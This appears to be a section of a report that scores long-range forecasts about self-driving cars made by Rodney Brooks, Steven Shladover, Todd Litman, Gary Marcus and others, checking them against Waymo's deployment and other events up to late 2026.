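Brooks's mistake was the order of events. He expected driverless taxis with fixed stops to spread to ten cities and then to fifty before any city had one that picked people up anywhere. San Francisco had pick-up anywhere before Waymo operated in a fourth city. A reader told Brooks in 2018 that the sequence of inventions was more informative than the dates, and Brooks agreed that the sequence had helped him choose the dates, so it is fair to score the sequence too.

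Brooks seems to have misjudged which part of running a driverless taxi service was hard. Stopping wherever a passenger wants is difficult on a crowded street. Waymo made this easier by letting the car choose a place nearby, but there is no similar way to simplify expanding into dozens of cities.

### The taxi that came eight years early

The prediction people argue about is that driverless taxis that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points would arrive no earlier than January 1, 2032. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, seven and a half years before that date. Brooks accepted that the service "looks and feels like this" but would not mark himself wrong, because remote staff help the cars.

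He had raised a similar objection in January 2019, long before anyone could ride without a driver in San Francisco. In a comment added to the fixed-stop entry, he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". That ruled out remote driving, whereas Waymo's staff advise the car rather than drive it. His condition grew stricter over the next two years. By January 2021 he wanted reporters to ask whether a distant employee could even tell a car to stop or give it a point to drive to. A year later he wrote that in 2018 a self-driving car had meant one with nobody in the loop at a company office.

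The critics are right that Brooks changed his definition, but he made the last change before the event it was supposedly meant to exclude. He may not have thought about remote help in 2018, since his original post doesn't mention it.

Brooks's view of what riders had been promised also comes from his own rides in Cruise cars. He wrote that he was embarrassed to have believed that no person was monitoring them. This is surprising because his scorecard three years earlier had reported that a remote employee watched every one of Cruise's driverless test cars. Perhaps he assumed that the company had stopped doing so when it opened the service to the public. If a roboticist who had written about remote monitoring could make this mistake, ordinary riders probably didn't know about the monitoring.

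Brooks's best argument for his position on what remote workers contribute comes from an incident outside his house in November 2025. A FedEx truck was parked on his steep street with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past, and Brooks walked toward it until it backed up. It tried twice more. Then it waited, turned at an angle across the road, paused, and drove away uphill. He inferred that a remote worker had finally looked at the scene and told the car where to go.

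If he is right about that, the car failed to interpret something any human driver would have understood at once, and a person had to interpret it for the car. On this view, the hard problem he expected to last until 2032 is still unsolved, and Waymo has found a way to run a taxi service without solving it.

That describes the technology well, but his entry was about a service. In 2018 he insisted that businesses in operation counted, not technical feats, and in January 2026 he again said his list was partly about the speed of large-scale deployment. His entry is wrong about when people in San Francisco could summon a car with nobody at the wheel, regardless of what remote staff do.

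Brooks argues that the promises of 2018 implicitly meant Level 4 and that cars with remote help fall short of it. Examples in the standard that defines Level 4 contradict him, so this part of his case fails unless Waymo's cars turn out to depend on their remote staff for safety.

In his 2024 scorecard, Brooks gave "economics" as the reason full autonomy matters. A driverless taxi is supposed to be cheap because nobody has to pay a driver, but paying remote staff reduces that saving. Waymo's figures from February 2026 allow a rough estimate of how much. With 11,760 agent hours for 400,000 rides a week, each agent hour covered about 34 rides. If an agent hour costs $50 in all, remote assistance adds about $1.50 to the cost of a ride. A taxi driver could give only a small fraction of 34 rides in an hour, so nearly all of the saving remains.

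His argument is stronger if it counts all the workers who support the cars. Waymo pays people around $20 through an app called Honk to do jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, and other workers clean, charge and tow the cars. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 workers for every car, though Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, replied that this probably included cleaners and mechanics. A human driver does much of this work without extra pay. But a car that drove without any human advice would need cleaning just as often, so these costs are relevant to the business but provide very little evidence about whether the car drives itself.

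Brooks contrasts Waymo with his own company, Robust.AI, whose warehouse robots have no remote operators and "just work". He says any worker nearby can grab one and point it somewhere else. This is also human help, but it costs Robust.AI nothing because the customer's staff provide it. A driverless car stuck in traffic has nobody beside it who could do the same.

One of Brooks's complaints does rest on the wording of his entry, which required arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. Waymo decides where to collect him and rarely stops at his door. Sometimes it lets him out half a block away in the rain, and he can't change the drop-off point. In 2018 he noted beside the entry that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do what it required, and they can stop exactly where a passenger asks. On a very strict reading, then, Waymo's service doesn't qualify. But most people would say that a taxi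 that takes them from any address to any other, give or take half a block, has arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. The service has nothing like the marked stops in his earlier entries.

### What the critics say

calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard* (2026), a discussion thread on the technology forum Hacker News, contains a short version of the whole dispute. A commenter accused Brooks of "heavy handed rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had driven about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. Another replied that the companies were the ones doing the lawyering, because a disengagement does not include remote help. The critic had not known that. He then agreed that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would not be Level 4 either, and others in the thread noted that nobody outside the companies knew the true rate.

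This exchange is useful because the critic gave a number, which Brooks has never done. If any remote help disqualifies a car, a car that needs help once a year is not driverless, and the term no longer distinguishes a service that works from one that doesn't. If some amount is acceptable, he needs to say how much. Without a limit, he can avoid marking the 2032 entry wrong for as long as Waymo employs anyone to help its cars remotely.

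The way he treated other people's excuses also counts against him. In January 2021 he refused to let companies blame Covid for missing their dates. He wrote that if he allowed that, he would also have to accept as excuses that a problem had been harder than they expected or that the market had disliked the product. His predictions were "precisely about the unexpected" having more effect than other forecasters thought. Remote assistance was unexpected and had a large effect, but it doesn't excuse him under the same rule for making the taxis arrive early.

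Brooks has a better defense in his 2018 condition that a service be a sustainable business, though he seldom uses it for this entry. In January 2026 he put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year. A year earlier he had guessed that the company had spent well over $10 billion. These figures don't describe a proven business, even though Hubbard reported 1.5 million rides a month in California by September 2026. If Waymo ran out of money in 2028, Brooks could fairly claim that the service had been a very large demonstration. But he set no test for a sustainable business, so this defense can't settle the matter. His stated reason for withholding the red mark is the remote staff.

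Taken literally, the entry is wrong by about eight years. Because he said he was 100% sure, it also gets the worst possible Brier score.

The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) introduced Brooks's scorecard in the first week of January and described skeptics as "ultimately validated" by the order that took robotaxis off the streets. That order applied to Cruise, not Waymo, which was still operating and opened its rides to everyone in San Francisco less than six months after the article appeared.

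### "Every few miles"

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that people believed remote staff gave the cars commands "every few miles of driving". A year earlier he had put the interval at one to two miles. He gave no source for Waymo either time. The figure resembles one The New York Times reported for Cruise in 2023, a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles, and he may have applied it to Waymo.

California's count for Waymo, one stop for remote assistance every 206 miles, doesn't support it, though that count leaves out the quickest help. The number of staff gives a check from the other direction. At about 340 miles per agent hour, the February 2026 figure, different rates of help would have kept the agents this busy:

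| Miles between requests | Requests per agent per hour | Time between requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 227 | 16 seconds |
| 3 | 113 | 32 seconds |
| 5 | 68 | 53 seconds |
| 20 | 17 | 3.5 minutes |
| 206 | 1.7 | 36 minutes |

At one request every three miles, each agent would have to handle a new request about every half minute, around the clock. Nobody could study a street scene properly at that pace and still have time for emergencies. That rate is just possible if most requests need almost no human attention. Vogt said that many of Cruise's requests resolved themselves before a person looked at them, and that others took only seconds to confirm. So a Waymo car might conceivably send a request every few miles, but it is very unlikely that a person gives it real help that often.

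The critic on Hacker News would have rejected the Level 4 label for a car that needed help every 10 to 20 minutes. At an average of 15 miles per hour, that is once every 2.5 to 5 miles, about the rate Brooks believed. If the true figure is closer to once every 20 miles, the cars go about 80 minutes between requests and easily meet the critic's standard. He and Brooks would then have disagreed mainly about how often the cars need help, which Waymo could settle by publishing the figure.

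### Fifty cities under a looser rule

In July 2026, 18 months before the date in his prediction about the fifty cities, Brooks declared that he had been right. He wrote that he had meant truly driverless taxis, but "the world has changed out from under me", so he would count services with remote operators. He still would not count cars with a safety driver in either front seat, which ruled out Tesla's service as he understood it.

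He reasoned that Waymo, which had served five cities in 2025, would reach its planned ten in 2026 but would then have to grow fivefold in 2027, and he could not see how. He also thought the company was retreating in some ways. It had taken its cars off freeways on May 19 after several safety incidents, and on July 4 they had caused traffic jams lasting hours across the north side of San Francisco as people went to see the fireworks.

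The number of cities was already out of date when he wrote. Waymo had reached ten in February and had 14 by September. (Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), a CNN report from November, gives 13 operating areas, perhaps because of a different counting method.) His conclusion still looks safe. Waymo added about one city a month in 2026 and would need to add more than two a month from September on to reach fifty by the end of 2027. One territory can include several large cities, as the Bay Area service does with San Francisco and San Jose, but counting them separately wouldn't come close to making up the difference. The freeway trouble also returned in November, when Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide after a ban in California.

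Relaxing the rule did not hurt Brooks's score, as a comparison with the other entry shows, although the change sounds generous and he remarked that it made the prediction easier to fail.

| Remote help | Fifty cities, NET 2028 | Free pick-up in one city, NET 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Very likely right | Wrong by about eight years |
| Not allowed | Right so far, with no qualifying cities | Right so far |

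Brooks's fifty-city prediction holds under both rules, so the choice of rule affects only his 2032 prediction, where he keeps the strict one. In the same post, he gives Waymo's taxis as his first example of hemming and hawing, and says he wants credit when events haven't happened in the way everyone said they would. He can't consistently apply both rules, because if the world has changed so much that remotely assisted taxis count in fifty cities, they also count in the single city that the 2032 prediction requires.

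### Waymo and Zoox

By then Brooks had started a new set of predictions, without exact years, for the decade up to January 1, 2036. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he named Waymo and Zoox as the two companies that would determine whether self-driving cars succeed or disappear in the United States, adding, "No one else matters." In his view, the key measure would be how often humans have to intervene, because that would decide whether the companies make money.

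He named only two because of the capital required. Cruise had spent about $10 billion before General Motors gave up on it. If Waymo and Zoox failed as well, he argued, hardly any investor would pay for another attempt, and the idea would be shelved for many years. In January 2025 he had been gloomier, saying that unless Waymo expanded quickly and came within sight of a profit within two years, large-scale use of what he called "watered down autonomy" would be dead for a decade or two. With those two years almost over, Waymo has met the first condition by expanding from three cities to 14, but its finances are less clear.

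Tesla is the obvious risk to the new forecast. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that the company was not on a path to a real service and that its taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. By September, Tesla had registered some of those cars in Texas, but its service was still tiny compared with Waymo's. Zoox is also small, and in July Brooks did not consider its San Francisco service really open to the public.

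The forecast is hard to score because Brooks didn't define success or explain how to tell which companies had determined it. It would clearly fail if Waymo and Zoox both closed while Tesla or a newcomer built a large robotaxi business. Brooks also judges human help differently here than in his mark for the 2032 entry, where any help keeps a car from being driverless. In the new forecast, he treats help as a cost that a company can reduce, so a service that still uses some can count as both self-driving and successful.

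## Transport researchers' long-range forecasts: Shladover and Litman

Brooks mostly predicted when particular services would arrive in particular kinds of city. Transport researchers looked further ahead, since planning a highway or a parking garage means guessing what traffic will be like decades later. Two of them made dated, skeptical forecasts early. Steven Shladover, who helped found PATH, a California research program on automated driving at Berkeley, asked when a car would be able to drive itself anywhere. Todd Litman, who founded the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, an independent research organization, asked when driverless cars would be common enough to change how people travel.

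### The argument for 2075

Shladover's case against early Level 5 cars begins with how rarely people crash. In Scientific American, he used US figures for 2011, which work out to one fatal crash for every 3.3 million hours of driving and one injury crash for every 64,000 hours. Someone who drove day and night would go about 377 years between fatal crashes and seven years between injury crashes. He argued that an automated car should be at least that safe.

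This would require software that doesn't freeze as laptops do, he wrote, because in traffic a delay of a tenth of a second can be dangerous. He thought engineers would need ways to mathematically prove a program correct before using it, but such methods worked only for very simple programs. Checking the finished code would be just as hard. He wrote that half the cost of a new aircraft goes into verifying its software, even though flying is easier to automate than driving. An autopilot rarely deals with more than one or two other planes and has tens of seconds to react, while a car must track dozens of objects and respond within fractions of a second.

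A year earlier, Shladover (2015), in *Road Vehicle Automation History, Opportunities and Challenges*, a set of lecture slides, had tried to measure the difference. He scored seven aspects of the problem in powers of ten and added them up:

1 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 3 − 4 = 10

In order, the terms represent the number of objects each vehicle tracks, the number of vehicles in the region, the accuracy of distance measurements, the accuracy of speed measurements, the time available to react, the cost per vehicle and the number of units built each year. Only the last makes cars easier to automate than planes. Adding the powers of ten multiplies the factors, so the total implies that automating cars is ten billion times harder than automating aircraft. The list is useful, but the total isn't, because a driverless car doesn't have to monitor the million vehicles in its region. Dropping that term cuts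 the total to a million. A sensor that must be 1,000 times as accurate also doesn't take 1,000 times as long to invent.

Even good software would leave the problem of convincing regulators, insurers and customers. Shladover estimated that testers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, if not billions. A short calculation supports him. If fatal crashes happen at random at an average rate *r* per hour, the chance of having none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that a car is no worse than human drivers, a tester needs that chance to be 5% or less when *r* is the human rate, which means that *rT* must be about 3:

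*T* ≈ 3 × 3.3 million hours ≈ 10 million hours

At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. By August 2026, Waymo had driven 200 million driverless miles in total, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

Waymo therefore opened its service years before it could have had the proof that Shladover described. This was possible partly because injury crashes are about 50 times as common as fatal ones, so the same calculation for injuries needs only about 6 million miles. A company can also start with a few cars in an easy suburb and gather more evidence as it grows. Shladover was right about how much driving a full proof would take, but wrong to assume it was needed before a service could open.

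Shladover's last technical point was that sensors must detect practically every dangerous object, yet almost never make the car brake for a harmless one. Aircraft makers get reliability by installing several copies of critical equipment. Shladover ruled that out for cars because ordinary families have to be able to afford them, and he allowed about $3,000 per vehicle in his slides. A taxi company can spend far more, since a full day of fares helps cover the cost of each car. Waymo's cars cost around $70,000 each.

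He didn't expect machine learning to solve these problems. Two identical cars that kept learning on the road would behave differently after a year, he wrote, so nobody could vouch for either. That is a good objection to cars that learn separately, but a company can train its software centrally and install the same version in every car.

These are reasons to expect a long delay, but they would support 2055 or 2100 just as well as 2075. Shladover didn't estimate how fast software verification or sensors were improving, or how many years each breakthrough would take. In his May 2015 slides, he put Level 5 "many decades" away, well after 2040. In his June 2016 article, he gave the date as 2075 and explained the change only by saying that people had been misquoting his earlier date. The article reports no new evidence from the 13 months in between.

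### What readers made of the date

Shladover forecast 2075 for cars that can drive in every situation. Nobody has built one, so the forecast is still open and will probably remain so for a long time.

Readers often took the 2075 forecast to mean something else. Jarrett Walker, as described earlier, concluded that robotaxis would have to wait for Level 5. The blog post *Overselling the Automated Car* (2016) turned 2075 into the date of "widespread adoption", which is a different event from the first working car. In the South China Morning Post's *Driving towards driverless cars*, a columnist presented the forecast as a sober verdict on the driverless future. The original Scientific American article encouraged this because its summary, which a reader copied into the forum thread *Scientific American Article*, put "robotic chauffeurs" decades away. Waymo passengers would probably use that term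 for the cars they already ride in.

The readers had better grounds than that, because Shladover's own 2015 slides give "Automated taxi (even for children)" as an example of a Level 5 system. Another slide lists electronic taxi service, driverless deliveries and empty cars that reposition themselves under Level 5, all "many decades" away. Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix five years after those slides, and to everyone in San Francisco after nine. Its cars drive almost half of their California miles empty.

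Shladover may have been thinking of taxis that go anywhere. A grid on one of his slides lists "some urban streets" separately from "everywhere", so he understood that a car might handle one but not the other. But his 2015 and 2016 lists of the Level 4 systems he expected within a decade omitted taxis that serve part of a city. His writing misled readers on the question most of them cared about, even though 2075 may turn out to be correct.

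The forecast may also turn out to be correct for commercial reasons. A company that can serve every large city has little to gain from mastering unpaved mountain roads in a blizzard. If nobody bothers to build a Level 5 car by 2075, the forecast will have been correct, but we still won't know whether Shladover judged the engineering correctly.

### The systems he expected sooner

Shladover's article is more useful for scoring where it predicts what would arrive within ten years, because that period ended in June 2026.

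| System | His timing in 2016 | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that park themselves in specially equipped garages | Within ten years | Right, but very rare |
| Slow driverless shuttles on campuses and in pedestrian zones | Within ten years | Partly right |
| Private cars that drive themselves on mapped freeways in good weather, with no human backup | Within ten years, and probably the most widespread Level 4 system | Wrong |
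| More automated buses and trucks on roads or lanes of their own | "Soon" | Too vague to score |
| Level 3 cars, apart from traffic-jam systems | Possibly never | Mostly right so far |

German authorities approved driverless parking for one garage at Stuttgart airport in 2022, which makes the first entry true but hardly changes how people park. The shuttles went through many trials but got no further. The Society of Actuaries' *Automated Vehicle Update* notes that all driverless demonstrations up to late 2019 had an attendant on board or active remote oversight.

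His worst forecast was for automated freeway driving. He expected carmakers to sell cars that could drive themselves on designated stretches of freeway and "limp home" without help if something broke. The 2015 slides had listed a start between 2020 and 2025, with a question mark. No carmaker sold such a car by the end of 2026. Mercedes-Benz came closest with its Level 3 system, which still needed a human on standby.

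He did much better on Level 3. He reported that some carmakers would skip the level because they thought it was too hard to get a driver who had been reading or sleeping to take over quickly in an emergency. He made an exception for systems that work in traffic jams. The Mercedes system, since dropped, nearly fit that exception, but it worked at higher speeds than the stop-and-go driving he had in mind. He may still turn out to be wrong, since China has issued its first permits for Level 3 models.

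In these forecasts, Shladover was too optimistic about private cars and overlooked driverless taxis. His background may explain both errors. PATH had demonstrated lines of automated cars in 1997 and of automated trucks in 2011, and in his slides he recommended starting on protected roads with buses and trucks, which professionals drive and maintain. Automation would then spread from the simplest roads to the rest. Waymo went straight to city streets and reached the freeways later. Brooks made a similar mistake when he expected reserved lanes and fixed stops to come first.

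### Litman's method

Litman has reissued *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* since 2013, and Bansal and Kockelman, two transport engineers at the University of Texas, called it one of the most cited studies of the subject. Litman treats self-driving as one more feature that carmakers will add to cars, and looks at how long such features usually take to spread rather than at how hard driving is.

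The first step is to look at earlier features. These figures are from the February 2020 edition, Litman (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*.

| Feature | Time to spread | Typical extra cost | Share it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 50 years | $1,500 | 90% in the US, 50% worldwide |
| Air bags | 25 years | A few hundred dollars | 100%, because US law required them |
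| Hybrid engines | More than 25 years | $5,000 | About 4% at the time |
| Navigation systems | More than 30 years | $500 and falling | Probably over 80% |

Litman then assumes a year when fully autonomous cars go on sale. At first they are expensive and unreliable, so few people buy them. Their share of new sales rises as the extra cost falls from large to moderate to minimal, until full autonomy is standard on most new cars.

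Because cars last a long time, new features normally take three to five decades to reach 90% of the cars on the road. Newer cars are driven more, however. A car travels about 15,000 miles in its first year, 10,000 in its tenth and 5,000 in its fifteenth, so the autonomous share of travel is larger than the autonomous share of vehicles.

Suppose that every car lasts exactly 20 years, that annual sales stay constant, and that the autonomous share of sales rises steadily from zero to 50% over 20 years. At the end of that period, a quarter of the cars on the road will be autonomous, because the share of sales averaged 25%. If each car's yearly mileage also falls steadily from 15,000 to 5,000 over its life, the autonomous cars will do about 29% of the driving. All of Litman's tables show the same pattern, with the autonomous share highest for sales, lower for travel and lowest for the fleet.

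The accounting in this part of the method is sound. The percentages for new sales are much weaker, because Litman doesn't derive them from the earlier features by any formula. Those features also spread at very different rates. If self-driving spreads as air bags did, the law will require it in every new car within 25 years, but if it spreads as hybrid engines did, only a few percent of new cars will have it by then. His table shows its share of sales rising smoothly to 80–100%, as though one of these histories were typical.

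Bansal and Kockelman, in *Forecasting Americans’ Long-Term Adoption of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, criticized forecasts such as Litman's for extrapolating from old trends without asking what buyers would pay. They surveyed 2,167 Americans and found that nearly 59% would pay nothing extra for full self-driving. In their simulation, 24.8% of privately held cars and light trucks would have it by 2045 if its price fell 5% a year and willingness to pay didn't change. If the price fell 10% a year and willingness to pay rose 10% a year, the share would be 87.2%. This approach models buyers more carefully, but the range is so wide that most results in 2045 would fit inside it.

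### One table in three editions

Litman's main table had the same percentages in 2015, in 2020 and in April 2026, but not the same decades.

| Stage | Decade in 2015 | Decade in 2020 and 2026 | Share of new sales | Share of vehicles | Share of travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large extra cost | 2020s | 2030s | 2–5% | 1–2% | 1–4% |
| Moderate extra cost | 2030s | 2040s | 20–40% | 10–20% | 10–30% |
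| Minimal extra cost | 2040s | 2050s | 40–60% | 20–40% | 30–50% |
| Standard on most new vehicles | 2050s | 2060s | 80–100% | 40–60% | 50–80% |

Litman moved the whole table back ten years. He seems to have done this between 2018 and February 2020, because in the conclusions of the 2018 edition of *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* he still predicted that affluent people would buy autonomous cars in the 2020s. Neither the abstract of the February 2020 edition nor the passage introducing its table mentions the change.

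The shift was a reasonable response to events, but it also shows where the method is weakest. Adoption curves start when a product goes on sale, so they can't predict that date. Litman has to assume it, and every later date depends on it. In *Ready or waiting?*, a magazine article based on the report, Litman (2014) assumed "for argument's sake" that people would be able to buy fully autonomous cars around 2020, which was close to what the industry was promising. He warned that technical problems might delay them until the 2030s or 2040s, but he based his projected market shares on 2020.

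As a result, the early editions of a skeptical forecast were far too optimistic about the 2020s. If 2% of new cars sold were autonomous, Americans would be buying around 300,000 of them a year, but in late 2026 they couldn't buy any. The 2015 figure for travel was also too high, even counting robotaxis. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so 1% would be over 30 billion, and Waymo has driven 200 million in its entire history. The 2020s have three years left, which is too little time to close a gap that large.

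Litman's assumed sale date has since moved in the other direction.

| Edition | Fully autonomous cars go on sale | Half of new cars are autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 (article) | Around 2020 | 2040s |
| February 2020 | 2030s | 2050s |
| June 2020 | Late 2020s in the abstract, 2030s in the main text | About 2045 |
| April 2026 | Late 2020s | About 2045 |

Litman's June 2020 edition appeared four months after the previous one and moved the sale date earlier in one place but not in another. It also added a row to the table giving autonomous cars 0% of sales, vehicles and travel in the 2020s. The other rows did not change, so the text no longer matches the table. The text suggests that autonomous cars could make up half of new sales by 2045, but the table's highest figure for that decade is 40%.

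By April 2026, Litman had settled on the late 2020s throughout *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (2026). He also moved the time when most benefits start to become significant from the 2050s to the 2040s. The summary and the prediction section again don't mention the change. This is awkward because in both editions Litman singles out Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless-car project, for saying in 2015 that his son would never need a driver's license and then giving a much more modest forecast in 2019. Litman was right to notice this, but his own forecast had moved by a decade in the same period.

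Some of the text in the 2026 edition is out of date. Litman still writes that autonomous vehicles will, optimistically, be safe and reliable by 2025. He also repeats a line from June 2020 that reliable Level 5 cars may be five years away or may need another 25. Each time he reissues the report with that line, the forecast moves later, from 2025–2045 in 2020 to 2031–2051 in 2026. In a box on taxis, he describes tests that began near Phoenix in 2017 and says the technology needs more development before it can expand to more congested cities. When that edition came out, Waymo had been open to everyone in San Francisco for almost two years.

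Others also changed Litman's dates when they repeated them. Bansal and Kockelman gave "by 2040" as the date for his 2015 forecast of about 50% of sales, though his table gave it for the 2040s as a whole. Mobility Lab made a bigger change in its headline, *Fully Driverless Cars Will Be Ready in 2060, Report Finds* (2015). In the article itself, 2060 was roughly when driverless cars would saturate the market and middle-income families could afford them, about 40 years after Litman's projections assumed the first ones would go on sale.

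### Private cars and company fleets

Litman's method depends on households buying the cars. Every earlier feature in his list is something a family chooses when it replaces its car, and his stages follow the price the family pays. But driverless cars arrived in fleets owned by companies. This was foreseeable by the end of 2019, when the Society of Actuaries observed that nearly every plan for driverless vehicles on public roads, with the possible exception of Tesla's, relied on a professional fleet operator.

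A company running a fleet of driverless taxis can put new cars on the street without waiting for families' old cars to wear out. Its cars also don't have to go everywhere, because a passenger only needs the taxi to complete one trip. Private buyers want a car that can reach places like a ski cabin or their in-laws' house, which is why Litman worried about "access anxiety", the fear that a car won't be able to get where its owner needs to go.

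A robotaxi also drives much more than a family car. Waymo's February 2026 figures of over 4 million miles a week for 3,000 vehicles come to about 69,000 miles per vehicle a year, compared with about 12,000 for the average American car in Litman's February 2020 edition. If robotaxis were 1% of all vehicles, they would do

(1 × 69,000) ÷ (1 × 69,000 + 99 × 12,000) ≈ 5.5%

of all driving. The first row of Litman's table gives at most 4% of travel for 1–2% of vehicles. Much of a robotaxi's mileage is empty, so its share of passenger trips would be smaller, but its share of traffic is what fills the roads.

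Litman's 2018 edition predicted that self-driving taxi and van services might become available during the 2020s and 2030s, and the taxi services have since arrived. The 2020 and 2026 editions say that such services may become widely available by the 2030s, which looks quite plausible. He also expected local taxis to be among the first vehicles to be automated. However, he never gave taxis a line in the table, which still describes the 2020s as a decade of "development and testing". The zeros in that row are correct to the nearest percent, but a planner reading it would learn nothing about the roughly 4,000 Waymo cars on American streets.

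He also underrated Level 4. The February 2020 edition said that most benefits needed Level 4 or 5. The June 2020 edition narrowed this to Level 5, on the grounds that only Level 5 cars can carry people who can't drive and travel empty to pick up passengers. The 2026 edition says the same, although Waymo's Level 4 cars do both every day.

Litman's broader argument has held up much better. He told city transport planners in 2014 that driverless cars would have only modest effects for the foreseeable future, and the effects were still modest in late 2026. The optimists he was arguing against included Kok and colleagues, who predicted in 2017 that fleets of autonomous electric vehicles would carry 95% of US passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval. They were right that companies would own the cars, but the slow pace that Litman correctly predicted mattered far more to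 a city deciding in 2017 whether to build a bus line.

Litman's cost estimates may be too optimistic. He expected driverless taxis to cost less than ordinary taxis and ride-hailing, but in 2026 a robotaxi ride still cost more than an ordinary ride-hailing trip.

### Other transport specialists

The magazine that published Litman's 2014 article printed short comments from other specialists beside it. Jack Opiola of D'Artagnan Consulting was the most definite. He wrote that a car able to master urban driving without human help "isn't going to happen in our lifetimes. Full stop!" He described such a car as driving itself among pedestrians, buses and roadworks while the person inside reads a newspaper. Ten and a half years later, anyone in San Francisco could take such a ride. Opiola could argue that Waymo's remote staff are the human help he had excluded, but this would be a weak defense, because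 passengers could read a newspaper while the car drove, as he had described.

Bob Poole of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made a safer prediction. He was "very skeptical" that within a decade or two autonomous vehicles would double highway capacity or replace private cars with on-demand services. Almost 13 years later he is still right. Peter Samuel, who ran a news site about toll roads, was too optimistic. He expected that by 2020 many roads would be able to carry self-steering cars precise enough to drive faster in much narrower lanes.

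Paul Sorensen of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, declined to give a date. He mentioned an affordable driverless taxi service as one possibility for cities and advised planners to prepare for several futures, then adapt. Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020), writing at MIT, also listed the likely timeline among the questions they had not fully answered. Neither statement can be scored, but a planner who followed Sorensen's advice would have been better prepared for Waymo than one who believed Opiola's prediction.

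S&P Global Mobility's *Autonomous Vehicle Reality Check* (2023) avoided a recurring problem in Shladover's and Litman's forecasts by treating taxis and private cars separately. It predicted that for the next ten years autonomous technology would be limited to robotaxi fleets in certain areas and hands-free private cars that still need some driver supervision. Three years later, that describes the American market well. The company had an easier task than Shladover or Litman because robotaxis were already carrying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco by September 2023. The forecast could still prove wrong if, before late 2033, a carmaker sells a car that needs no human attention.

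## AI critics on driverless cars: Gary Marcus and others

Shladover and Litman reasoned from crash rates and car sales. Critics from AI research objected instead to how the driving software learned. The best known is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist formerly at New York University who has argued for decades that machine learning alone can't produce reliable reasoning. He seldom gave a year in his claims about cars, so his record takes more interpretation than Brooks's.

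### The edge-case argument

Marcus set out the argument in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* in August 2023, a week after California let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. He argued that a machine-learning system does well when a new situation resembles the many examples it learned from, but nobody can be sure what it will do otherwise. Unfamiliar situations keep coming up on the road, and engineers can't list them all in advance. A person who knows little about parades can still reason that a crowd in the road means they should stop and wait, but a car may fail to match the crowd to anything it has learned.

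Most of this comes from a 2016 interview that Marcus quotes at length in the essay. He said the cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain and unfamiliar situations. He added that software trained among relaxed Californian drivers might not work in New York. By 2023 he conceded that snow and rain had become less of a problem, but he still thought nearly every word of the interview applied.

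More data would do little to solve this if rarer kinds of situation were also proportionally more numerous, as an invented example shows. Suppose unusual situations come in six tiers. The first has 10 kinds of situation, each occurring once in a million miles. The second has 100 kinds, each occurring once in 10 million miles, and so on, with every tier holding ten times as many kinds that are each ten times as rare. Each tier then produces one surprise every 100,000 miles. If a company's data cover only the first tier, the other five together produce a surprise every 20,000 miles. Collecting ten times as much data covers the second tier as well, but the interval grows only to 25,000 miles.

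So the argument depends on how many very rare situations there are. If the later tiers held only a few kinds, extra data would help a great deal. Marcus gives striking examples but no estimate of their number. The finance writer Yves Smith, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2024), also assumes in a review of Christian Wolmar's book on driverless cars that there are too many rare events to get them all into the training data.

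Some of Marcus's examples are good edge cases, such as the driverless car that got stuck in concrete within a week of California's decision and the Tesla that ran into a parked jet. He also mentions ten cars that stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control center. That was a communications failure, and a car with perfect judgment might have stalled too if its designers had made it wait for a signal.

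### What Marcus predicted

The table separates his claims about Tesla from those about Waymo and the whole field.

| Date | Subject | Claim | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Field | Brute-force learning won't extend to driving in the streets | Wrong for the cities with service; no year given |
| July 2018 | Field | Expectations face a painful correction | Right; no year given |
| October 2023 | Waymo | Its methods might not carry over to new places | Wrong |
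| November 2023 | Tesla | Owners' cars won't earn money as driverless taxis this decade, maybe not the next | Right so far |
| November 2023 | Field | People will probably see the industry as an "epic fail" in a few years | Wrong so far |
| November 2023 | Field | Level 5 is a long way off if the cars lean heavily on remote staff | Right so far |
| January 2025 | Field | In 2025, use stays limited to a modest number of cities, mainly in the West and in good weather | Mostly right |
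| For 2029 | Field | Driverless taxi rides are common, but in under half of the world's major cities | Open |

*Apple wraps itself in AI just in time for another 'AI winter'* (Peters, 2018) quotes the 2018 claim from an article in The Verge. It was a good call. General Motors missed its 2019 launch date, Ford missed its 2021 date, and Cruise eventually closed.

Marcus's most definite claim is about Tesla. In *Rethinking "driverless cars"*, he wrote that people would not have their own cars "moonlighting" as driverless taxis before 2030. Three years remain, and no private owner can yet let a Tesla drive unsupervised. The driverless taxis in Austin don't refute him, because Tesla runs them. They were also few. In the summer of 2026 the company's head of AI software said they had driven a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles, less than 0.2% of what Waymo had driven by March, according to DSHR's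 Blog (2026). Still, the claim looks riskier than it did in 2023. Wellborn (2026), in *Waymo Already Won*, complains that the Austin service started with the same software any Tesla owner can buy. If that software can now drive without a monitor in one city, Tesla could conceivably let some owners there use it that way before 2030.

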